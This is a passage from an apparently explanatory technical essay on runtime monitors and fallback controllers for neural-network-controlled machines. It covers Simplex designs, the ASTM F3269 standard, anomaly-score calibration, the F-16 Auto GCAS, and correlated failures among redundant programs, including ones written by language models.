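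In each cycle, the fallback receives the primary's proposed command and tries to build a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state that is easy to keep safe. For a car, the plan might be to carry out the command, steer to the side of the road and stop. The monitor checks the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and lets the primary's command through. If not, the system follows the plan stored in the previous cycle, which the monitor has already checked. A faulty fallback therefore doesn't make the system less safe, but it does reduce performance, because the system abandons good commands when it has no valid plan to go with them.

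The design was tested in two simulations where the primary controller's commands would have caused a collision. In the first, twelve robots crossed a circle, and all of them reached the opposite side without colliding. In the second, fifteen F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle and stayed the required 1,500 feet apart, although their fallback used neural networks that sometimes give unsafe advice.

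This design shifts the difficulty to the monitor, which must verify a complete plan within one cycle and needs an accurate model of the machine to do so. A plan that is safe in the model may not be safe for an aircraft with ice on its wings. The design is more attractive when plans are easy to check, as when a robot only has to stop, than when the monitor would become as complicated as the controllers that could not be verified.

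### Adjusting commands or mixing them

A safety filter avoids the abrupt change of controller by adjusting the network's commands instead of replacing them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks. The filter usually has to solve an optimization problem whenever it corrects a command, and for many machines nobody can guarantee that the solver will finish in time. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter can also switch on and off rapidly, which makes the machine shudder and wears out its motors.

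Another option is to mix the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches:

u = (1 − σ) × u_network + σ × u_fallback

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but a mixture of two reasonable commands may be unreasonable. If the network steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight at it. A designer can prevent this by bringing the fallback in very early, but then loses much of the network's performance.

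A plain switch is simpler than these methods. It keeps one controller in charge at any moment, and the engineer can verify what that controller does. The soldier's change from rifle to pistol has the same advantage.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

Jäger and colleagues kept the switch and gave the system two fallbacks. Their robot had to follow a path and stay within a metre of it, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. One fallback aimed for 1 metre per second and could recover from more states, while the other aimed for 1.5 metres per second and recovered faster. The monitor accepted a command if either fallback could recover from the resulting state, and it could change from one fallback to the other during a recovery. It also adjusted the recoverable region to the curve of the path ahead.

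The test reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. In an idealized simulation, predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within a metre of the path in all 4,000 runs. Adding the second fallback helped modestly. With both, the monitor could let the robot drift 0.44 metres on average before switching, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two fallbacks alone.

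On the real robot, the same one-cycle prediction failed badly. In the worst test the robot ended up more than 11 metres from its path. The calculations had left out wheel slip, delays in the motors, and limits on how fast the robot could speed up or slow down, so by the time the monitor saw trouble one cycle ahead, it was too late. Predicting further ahead made the monitor act sooner:

| Prediction | Worst distance from the path on the real robot |
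|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

Only the longest prediction kept the robot within a metre in every test. With a ten-cycle prediction, the robot stayed within that limit when it had either fallback alone but exceeded it when it had both, because the monitor sometimes selected the faster fallback when the slower one would have been safer.

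The system did well in a more realistic trial, with a network trained to imitate a human driver and a prediction length of 12 cycles. Over three runs on an outdoor track, the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres. Apart from false alarms at the start and finish, the fallbacks acted about once per run, for roughly a second. However, the proof covered the robot as modelled in the equations, and the team had to find a prediction length with enough margin to protect the real robot by trial and error.

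*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses several fallbacks, each suited to a different rate at which the computer can read the sensors. Each must return the system to its normal operating region by a fixed deadline, which would rule out a fallback that keeps a machine safe but never returns it to normal operation.

### What the aviation standard requires

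ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, turns these ideas into requirements. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for drones. It applies to any "complex function", including a learned controller, that has not gone through aviation's usual checks.

Its central requirement concerns coverage. The designer lists the conditions in which each fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and those in which each monitor can detect trouble. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets of conditions that the fallbacks cover, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those that the monitors cover, the system as a whole covers

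(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

At least one fallback and at least one monitor must work at every point, and the designer must ensure the aircraft uses the system only where this is true. An army can't make the same rule, because it can't prevent a rifle from jamming when the enemy is out of pistol range.

The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the 0.2 seconds in the car example. The changeover must not jolt the aircraft dangerously, exactly one controller must be in command at any time, and the fallback must have a command ready when the monitor selects it. The designer also has to plan for failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback. If there are several fallbacks, the monitor needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the lowest risk.

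The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent frequent switching, and avoid using a fallback to make up for a badly designed primary controller. It leaves the thresholds and margins to the designer, so two aircraft could both comply and have very different chances of recovering.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write this edition of the standard, explain that the protective parts need the same level of assurance as the job they protect. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the strictest level if a failure of the learned controller could destroy the aircraft. The fallback must therefore still be certified, but a small program is much easier to certify than a large network. Manufacturers also gain some freedom to update the network without repeating the whole process, which is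 useful because they may retrain it every few months.

### When stopping is not safe

Some of the fallbacks in these experiments end by stopping. Nesti and colleagues' rover slows as it nears an obstacle, then halts and waits for a person to restart it. This is fine in a corridor, but a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway could cause another collision, so its fallback may have to do more than brake, such as finding the roadside and steering there.

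ASTM distinguishes "fail safe" fallbacks from "fail functional" ones, which keep some of the system's abilities. For a soldier with a jammed rifle, taking cover is fail safe, while drawing the pistol is fail functional.

An aircraft in flight needs a working controller, at least for a while. ASTM's first worked example is automatic ground collision avoidance, the kind of system that saved the F-16 student. The system returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of the terrain. It does not navigate or land, so in a case like the student's it depends on the pilot waking up. A drone whose network has failed permanently has no pilot to take over, and a fallback that only levels the wings would fly it until the battery ran out.

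The definition of the recoverable region exposes this problem if the state includes the right quantities. It requires the fallback to keep the system safe indefinitely. Level flight can meet that requirement in a model that leaves out fuel, but once the model includes fuel, level flight always ends in a crash, so a fallback that cannot land has an empty recoverable region. The designer then has to give the fallback a way to land or accept a weaker guarantee, such as keeping the aircraft safe for ten minutes while a remote pilot takes over. The 777's secondary control laws avoid this problem because the pilots are still there to choose a runway.

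Neural Simplex was also tested on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the pump cannot take insulin back, so the fallback turns the pump off. The retrained network made no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs, whereas the original, which was deliberately undertrained, had made one in every run.

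The test for a recoverable state checked only for low blood sugar. A patient who gets no insulin will eventually have high blood sugar, which is also dangerous. Turning off the pump is a good fallback for a short time, and Neural Simplex returns control to the network when it can. Under the original Simplex rule, where the primary stays off until somebody restarts it, the same fallback could harm a sleeping patient.

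### When a safe command ruins the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this problem in a driving simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish before its fuel ran out. They introduced faults into its high-level commands that could make it skip a checkpoint or take a route that used too much fuel, even while it drove safely.

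With no protection, the car completed its mission in 44% of 108 runs. An ordinary Simplex design also scored 44% and detected no mission faults. It worked as specified, but its definition of danger did not include the mission. Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicted the progress of the mission as well as the movement of the car, and raised the success rate to 73%. When it predicted only one step ahead, the rate was 52%, because it detected most of the faults too late to correct them.

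In a smaller test, a learned controller issued the commands. It completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with ordinary Simplex, and 75% with the mission monitor. With only 36 runs for each design, the difference between 28% and 25% means little, but the improvement to 75% is too large to be luck.

The remaining failures came mostly from the fallback, which had acted in all 30 of the main test's unsuccessful runs. It could only slow the car and follow its lane, so it could not return the car to a missed checkpoint. Ordinary driving safety also failed in 24 of the 30 runs, and dense traffic was a factor in 21.

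A designer could let the fallback plan a new route, but it would then need a map, a traffic model and a way to weigh fuel against time. This would make it more like a second primary controller, harder to verify and more likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Alternatively, the designer could decide in advance which missions the system may abandon. A robot carrying a parcel can stop and wait for help, but an ambulance with a patient on board needs a fallback that can still reach the hospital.

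## Noticing that the primary has failed

A soldier usually notices a stoppage within a second, because the rifle clicks, the trigger goes soft, or no shot follows. According to the U.S. Army's rifle circular, the soldier also checks the trigger after every shot, holding it back through the recoil and then easing it forward until a metallic click shows that it has reset. If there is no click, the soldier learns of the fault before needing the next shot.

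Rifles can also fail without any such sign. If a knock has shifted the sight, the rifle fires normally but the bullets land in the wrong place. Soldiers practise "calling the shot", which means saying where a bullet should have hit based on where the sights pointed when the rifle fired. A soldier who calls five good shots and sees all five land to the left has good reason to suspect the sight. But this check takes several shots, and the soldier has to see where they land.

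The dangerous failures of a learned controller are mostly like the shifted sight. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on images from clear mornings used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates immediately became unreliable, but the steering controller kept using them, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. The estimates never stopped, so a monitor that checked only for missing estimates would not have acted, and waiting until the aircraft left the runway would have been too late.

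### Watching the machine

One way to catch a silent failure is to monitor the machine that the network controls instead of the network itself. A state monitor checks whether the machine's position and speed are still inside the recoverable region. This check doesn't require knowing whether the network has a fault or what the fault is.

Nesti and colleagues tested this in 2025 by throwing a cardboard box in front of their rover as a network drove it down a corridor. The monitor, which used a laser scanner, triggered a stop within one cycle, a tenth of a second. It would have done so even if the network had been about to brake. Farther from an obstacle, the monitor only limited the rover's speed, first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1.

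The side margins were harder to set. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so wide margins would have often stopped the rover needlessly. The team chose narrow margins, which it considered safe partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. But the simulated attack described earlier doubled that limit, and margins that depend on the primary behaving normally offer the least protection when it fails.

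A state monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the state. In the taxiing simulation, other sensors measured the aircraft's speed, but only the network estimated its position. A state monitor using the network's estimates could have shown the aircraft near the centre line as it rolled onto the grass.

Adding a simple sensor does not always solve this. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can detect both but cannot tell them apart, and a car that stopped for everything would be little use. The designer then needs a second kind of monitor, which checks whether the network's inputs or outputs can be trusted.

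### Unfamiliar inputs and inconsistent outputs

Many of these monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training set accurately. When it gets a picture of a rainy runway, the rebuilt image differs more from the original, and the size of the difference serves as an anomaly score. Other monitors compare an image's brightness and noise with normal values, or compare activity inside the network with patterns recorded during training.

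A network may be right about an unfamiliar input, such as a car in a colour it has never seen, and wrong about a familiar one, such as an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test monitors on whether they catch the network's actual mistakes. They also report that several published methods did poorly in their own earlier comparison, despite good results in the original papers.

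A monitor can score well on a standard test and still be unusable. One common measure is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it is set to accept 95% of good ones. At that setting, a monitor checking ten camera pictures a second would reject a good picture every two seconds on average, and a car that braked each time could not drive normally.

Consistency checks look for outputs that do not make sense together. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish and reappear from one video frame to the next, and a detected car should be about the right size for its place in the picture. Like calling the shot, these checks compare what happened with what should have happened.

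A network that misses a dog in every frame is consistent, so a consistency check won't catch the mistake. Catching it requires comparing the network's output with something outside the network, such as a laser scanner that detects a solid object where the network reports empty road. This works well for shapes and distances, but a laser cannot check whether the network has read a speed limit sign correctly. A second camera may help, though rain can blur both cameras.

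### Choosing the alarm level from past failures

Somebody has to decide how high an anomaly score can go before the fallback takes over. Conformal calibration is a method for choosing that limit from recorded failures.

The engineer collects runs in which the network went wrong, and notes the score at the first moment when its error became too large. Suppose there are 99 such runs. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and sets the alarm to go off at the fifth lowest or anything above it. If the next failure happens under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking. The monitor misses the failure only if the score takes one of the five lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 5%. With n recorded failures and the limit at the k-th lowest score,

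P(miss | the network fails) ≤ k/(n + 1)

The formula holds however complicated the network is, and even if the anomaly score is poor. With a poor score, though, the limit has to be so low that the alarm goes off constantly. The number of recorded failures also restricts the miss rate the engineer can promise. With nine failures, the engineer cannot promise a miss rate below 10%, and promising one in a million would require almost a million failures.

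The most important condition is that future failures resemble the recorded ones. Sinha and colleagues add a term to their guarantee for any difference, but they have no general way to keep that term small. For example, a limit based on rain and snow is not guaranteed to hold for smoke. This is a problem because engineers want unfamiliar-input detection mainly for conditions they did not foresee, and they cannot collect examples of those in advance.

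### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues combined such a monitor with a fallback that braked the aircraft to a stop. They counted the network as failing when its estimate was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, which left the fallback some room to work.

While the network was in use, the controller made two plans at every step, one for continuing and one for braking. The braking plan had to keep the aircraft on the runway without further camera data. Both plans began with the same command, so the braking plan was still valid if the alarm went off one step later.

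The team used 100 simulated runs to set the alarm and 900 more to test it, with weather that included rain and snow. The miss rate stayed within the promised limit at every setting. When they allowed a 5% miss rate, there were almost no false alarms. When they allowed 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed.

So up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, even though false alarms were rare. Both can be true because the team counted an alarm as false only if the network's error stayed within the tolerance for the whole run. An estimate that is wrong by 1.4 metres counts as a failure, but the aircraft may still stay on the runway.

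These are good results for a monitor that needed only 100 runs to calibrate, compared with the 40,000 labelled images the network needed. But a 5% miss rate is high for aviation. If bad weather made the network fail once in 1,000 taxi runs, the monitor would miss a failure about once in 20,000 runs. Real weather could also differ from the simulator's, which would weaken the guarantee.

### Switching too early or too late

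Every alarm limit is a compromise between false alarms, in which the fallback replaces a network that was doing fine, and misses. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100,000 trips, and the network makes a dangerous mistake on 100 of them. Every mistake that the monitor misses causes a crash, and the fallback deals safely with the rest. The fallback stops the car, and a needless stop occasionally causes a crash too. With three invented settings for the alarm, the results might be:

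| Alarm setting | Misses | False alarms | Crashes if 1 needless stop in 1,000 causes one | Crashes if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 4,995 | 7 | 52 |
| Medium | 10 | 999 | 11 | 20 |
| Insensitive | 40 | 100 | 40 | 41 |

Without a monitor there would be 100 crashes, so every setting helps. The sensitive alarm is best if stopping is fairly safe, as it might be on quiet streets. On a motorway, where stopping is more dangerous, the same alarm would lead to 52 crashes, 50 of them from needless stops. To choose the best setting, a designer therefore has to know both how accurate the monitor is and how dangerous the fallback is.

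The sensitive alarm would go off 5,093 times, but only 98 of those alarms, about 2%, would be for real mistakes. A person reviewing them all might soon stop taking them seriously.

Designers can reduce needless takeovers by waiting for confirmation, but this delays the fallback. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks, or one every ten seconds on average. If the fallback acts only after three alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, needless takeovers fall to about one every 28 hours. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. The car in the earlier example needed 37.3 metres to stop, so the monitor would now have to start reacting at 41.3 metres or more.

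However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Low sun that causes the monitor to err in one frame will probably do the same in the next two. The real improvement would therefore be smaller, but the car would still travel the extra 4 metres.

### How the F-16 system avoids false alarms

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the F-16 student pilot, is a state monitor with a long record in service. It predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain and the path an emergency recovery would take. If a crash is imminent, it takes over and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does not check whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

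The system follows three rules, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last, even though the system was built for that purpose, because pilots can turn the system off and it cannot save anyone when it is off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

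To find out what pilots would count as a false alarm, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery no longer seems too early and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that window despite any errors in its map, measured position or prediction.

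Earlier systems measured the margin as height above the ground. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, explains that time is a better measure because it accounts for the aircraft's dive, speed and performance. For example, a jet at 2,500 feet that is descending at 500 feet per second and needs 1,500 feet to pull out must begin its recovery within 2 seconds. A jet at the same height that is descending at 100 feet per second and needs 100 feet has 24 seconds. An alarm set at 2,500 feet would give the first pilot barely enough warning and would bother the second too early.

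Moving the alarm limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better predictions can reduce both. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers adjusted the system's predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers after 2010, which widened its protection and made nuisance activations less likely.

The Air Force's test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. But they were planned tests, so the rate in real emergencies could be higher.

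The system has also performed well in service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the rest of the F-16's service life. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will get the system too. The US Navy will soon start fitting it to two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

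A count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up needlessly, so it cannot give the rate of either error. The developers expected some misses, since they designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

A designer should be careful about keeping the three rules in the same order for a learned controller. Putting non-interference ahead of preventing collisions makes sense when the primary is a trained pilot, who usually has a good reason for diving at the ground. An unverified network warrants less trust, and false alarms don't annoy it, though they might annoy its owners. The designer could reasonably put preventing collisions second. "Do no harm" should stay first, because a takeover that makes things worse is useless whatever the primary is.

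Auto GCAS also shows pilots when it is about to act. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the danger grows, and meet when the system takes over. The test pilots found this helpful, but Lyons and colleagues warn that it could tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground.

### Giving control back

When Auto GCAS returns control, the pilot has to be fit to take it. The student pilot who passed out in 2016 was lucky. Lockheed Martin reports that the pilot woke during the recovery and pulled up harder.

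If the limits for taking control away from the network and for returning it are the same, the two controllers may switch back and forth rapidly. The fallback brings the machine just inside the limit, the network takes over and repeats its mistake, and the fallback steps in again. At ten cycles a second, this could happen several times every second. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the two limits, as in the pendulum and rover experiments described earlier.

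A gap slows the switching, but it does not show that the network has recovered. If rain caused the mistake and it is still raining, the network will probably repeat the mistake after it regains control. A state monitor cannot detect this problem, because the machine's position may be safe when the network takes over. The designer also needs evidence about the network, such as an anomaly score that has stayed low for some time, or estimates that matched another sensor's readings while the fallback was in control.

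Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by never giving control back during a run. Their guarantee covers only the first failure, because they set the alarm using the first failure in each recorded run. Giving control back repeatedly would give the monitor more chances to miss a failure. If a network failed ten times on a trip and the monitor had an independent 5% chance of missing each failure, the chance of at least one miss would be about 40%.

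A sensible rule would therefore limit how many times control can return to the primary. After two or three takeovers on one trip, for example, a delivery robot could stay parked until a person had inspected it, though a drone would have to land first.

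## How much a fallback adds when failures are linked

The M9 pistol, the US Army's usual fallback in Iraq and Afghanistan, jammed more often than the carbine it backed up. *Soldier Perspectives on Small Arms in Combat* (Russell, 2006) reports a survey by the research organization CNA of 2,608 soldiers who had fired their weapon in a firefight and had come home within the past year. Of those who reported on the M9, 26% had a stoppage while fighting, compared with 19% for the M4 carbine.

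The pistol's stoppages were also worse. Russell reports that in 38% of the M9 cases and 18% of the M4 cases, the soldier tried to clear the stoppage but still couldn't use the weapon for much or all of the firefight. Only 54% of M9 users were confident that their weapon would fire without a stoppage, compared with 80% of M4 users.

### What an unreliable pistol is worth

A fallback that is worse than the primary can still be well worth carrying. The chance that a soldier had a serious stoppage was

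M4: 0.19 × 0.18 = 3.4%

M9: 0.26 × 0.38 = 9.9%

If the two weapons fail independently, the chance that both fail seriously is 3.4% × 9.9%, or about 0.3%. The pistol then covers nine out of ten serious rifle failures. If the pistol fails whenever the rifle does, the chance stays at 3.4% and the soldier has carried the pistol for nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on how likely the pistol is to fail once the rifle has failed:

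| Chance that the pistol fails, given that the rifle has | Soldiers in 10,000 with neither weapon |
|---|---|
| 9.9% (independent) | 34 |
| 20% | 68 |
| 50% | 171 |
| 100% | 342 |

If the army had issued a second M4 instead of the pistol, the backup would have been nearly three times as reliable on average. But if, half the time, the dust that jammed the first carbine also jammed the second, 171 soldiers would have had no working weapon, five times as many as with a pistol that failed independently of the carbine.

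These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. They come from soldiers' memories and cover a whole deployment, but a pistol stoppage defeats the fallback only if it happens in the same firefight as the rifle stoppage. Most of the soldiers had been in one to five firefights. If a soldier was in five, and each weapon had its bad stoppage in one of them at random, both stoppages would happen in the same firefight a fifth of the time, which would cut the 0.3% to about 0.07%.

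The M9 figure is also uncertain. Only 161 soldiers reported on the pistol, so the 9.9% comes from about 16 people, and the true value could easily be from 6% to 16%.

There is no way to tell from the survey whether a soldier's two weapons fail independently, because each soldier seems to have answered for only one. The numbers of soldiers reporting on each of the four weapons add up to almost exactly the number surveyed. There is some reason to expect a link, since soldiers with a cleaning kit were a third less likely to have a stoppage, and a soldier without one probably has two dirty weapons.

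### Why separately built systems fail together

Two systems can fail together even if they share no parts and their builders never met, because some situations are harder than others for both.

Take two programs that decide when a car should brake, written by separate teams. A demand is an occasion on which the car needs to brake. Suppose 99% of demands are easy, such as a parked lorry in daylight, and each program fails on 0.01% of them. The other 1% are hard, such as a cyclist in dark clothes at dusk, and each program fails on 10% of those. Assume also that on any given kind of demand, one program's failure has no effect on the other's. Each program's probability of failure on demand is then

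0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

and the probability that both fail is

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

Multiplying the two programs' separate failure rates would give 0.0011², or about 0.0000012. The real figure is some 83 times higher.

Multiplying the two failure rates underestimates how often both programs fail, because the primary is more likely to fail on hard demands, which the fallback then has to handle. Hard demands are rare, but 91% of a program's failures happen on them, so a demand that has defeated the primary is probably hard. The fallback fails on one demand in 910 when tested alone, but on one in 11 when the primary has already failed.

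Eckhardt and Lee set out this model in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended it to systems built by different methods. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the separate failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each system fails on a particular demand. The last term is the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. It is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both systems, and negative when demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. It is zero if either system is equally likely to fail on every demand, as with a part that cracks at random.

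In the braking example, the covariance makes this much difference:

| Which demands are hard | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| The same 1% for both programs | 100 |
| No link (the simple product) | 1.2 |
| A different 1% for each program | 0.2 |

Two systems with different weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, when the joint failure rate is the product of the two separate rates. This is the main statistical argument for giving the fallback a different job from the primary. A network may perform poorly around unusual objects, and a brake controller on slippery roads. If unusual objects turn up no more often on slippery roads than on dry ones, the two will rarely fail together.

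### What the 1986 experiment says about choosing a fallback

Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Three or more programs failed at once on 704 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number of such tests would be less than one.

The results for particular pairs of programs are more useful to someone choosing a fallback. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 tests. Program 20, written in California, passed more than 99.9% of all tests but failed all 323 of those, so using it as a fallback for program 8 would not have prevented any of the failures.

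Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27. It failed 9,656 times, about ten times as often as program 20. But it failed in only 36 of the 323 cases where program 8 failed, so as a backup it would have handled the other 287 correctly. A designer who chose between programs 20 and 22 by their test scores would have picked program 20, which was useless as a backup for program 8.

These pairs are extreme. Program 24, for instance, failed 260 times and never at the same time as any of the nine Virginia programs. But nobody could have told the good pairs from the bad ones by the programs' separate failure rates.

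Shared mistakes did not reliably predict joint failures either. Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not quite true on a computer with limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail together on only eight tests. Many joint failures happened because the same inputs triggered faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs.

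### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had produced different results. In one, six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, which is a different question, as the cosine mistake shows.

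The critics also objected to the method, saying that students had written the programs casually as classwork, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the six-page specification described too small a problem to allow diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their programs before the 200 tests, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a better rate than any the Los Angeles group had published. They had kept the specification short so that it would not dictate the algorithms. The critics' 64-page specification did dictate them, which left less room for diversity.

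Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics. The team collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson were clearly right that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. But they had no data on how professionals would do, and part of the criticism may have been right. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* that better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures greatly reduced the number of joint failures in a later experiment by Cai and colleagues. How strongly two programs' failures are linked therefore depends on how people build the programs, and a designer has to find out the strength of the link in each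 case.

Redundancy can still help when programs do not fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. Taking the majority answer of three of their programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004.

### Why nobody can simply measure the link

Testing cannot show how strongly failures are linked in a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli give an example of three programs that vote once a second, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

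The designer would have to narrow this range by observing how often two programs fail together. But if the system is as reliable as it should be, joint failures are as rare as failures of the whole system, so observing enough of them would take just as long. The very low failure rates people quote for redundant software therefore come mostly from assuming that the programs fail independently, rather than from tests.

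### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and several groups used them in 2026 to repeat the old experiments. In the repetition by Ron and colleagues, changing the programming language did not stop programs from failing together, because a mistake about circles is the same in any language. There were 419 joint failures among the Python programs, and the same number among the Rust programs and among the Pascal programs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 24, 5 and 3, respectively.

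That experiment used a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve models and 224 problems from programming contests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the share rose to 72%. The difficulty model predicts this increase, which is a problem for a fallback because it mostly has to work in unusual conditions.

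Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs in which only one has to be right. This is closer than voting to a primary with a fallback, although it assumes there is always a way to tell which of the two is right. They compared old programs that people had submitted to a contest website with new ones written by 14 language models.

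In one of their problems, the program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that a simple rule produces from any starting point between them. People found 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs hard, and failed on about 43% of those. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the inputs, so many people had evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first. The commercial language models failed on about 2.5% of the hard inputs.

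People and commercial models therefore had different weaknesses on this problem, and mixed pairs did best. The table shows the results for groups of programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands on average:

| Pair | How many times less often the pair fails than one program | Joint failures compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 59 times as many |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 3 times as many |
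| One of each | 6,342 | 1.6 times as many |
| Independent programs | 10,000 | the same |

In some groups the mixed pairs did even better than independent programs would have, because each program tended to succeed where the other failed. The third row of the braking table shows the same effect.

The result does not hold everywhere. On a problem about factorials, with programs that fail once in 100,000 demands, a mixed pair failed 407 times less often than a single program. This was the best of the combinations, but if the two programs had failed independently, the pair would have failed 100,000 times less often. Results for the most reliable groups are also the hardest to interpret, because a single remaining fault can dominate them.

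It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, as were models from the same developer. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right, but a designer shouldn't count on progress in AI to make failures less linked.

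Models can agree very strongly on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, so the group could have scored 98% with a monitor that recognized correct answers. But checking a legal answer is about as hard as producing one. A car's monitor has the easier task of checking whether the car can still stop.

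### A fallback that may have no faults at all

A pair of programs never fails if one of them is flawless. Littlewood and Rushby use this fact to get a guarantee without assuming that the programs fail independently.

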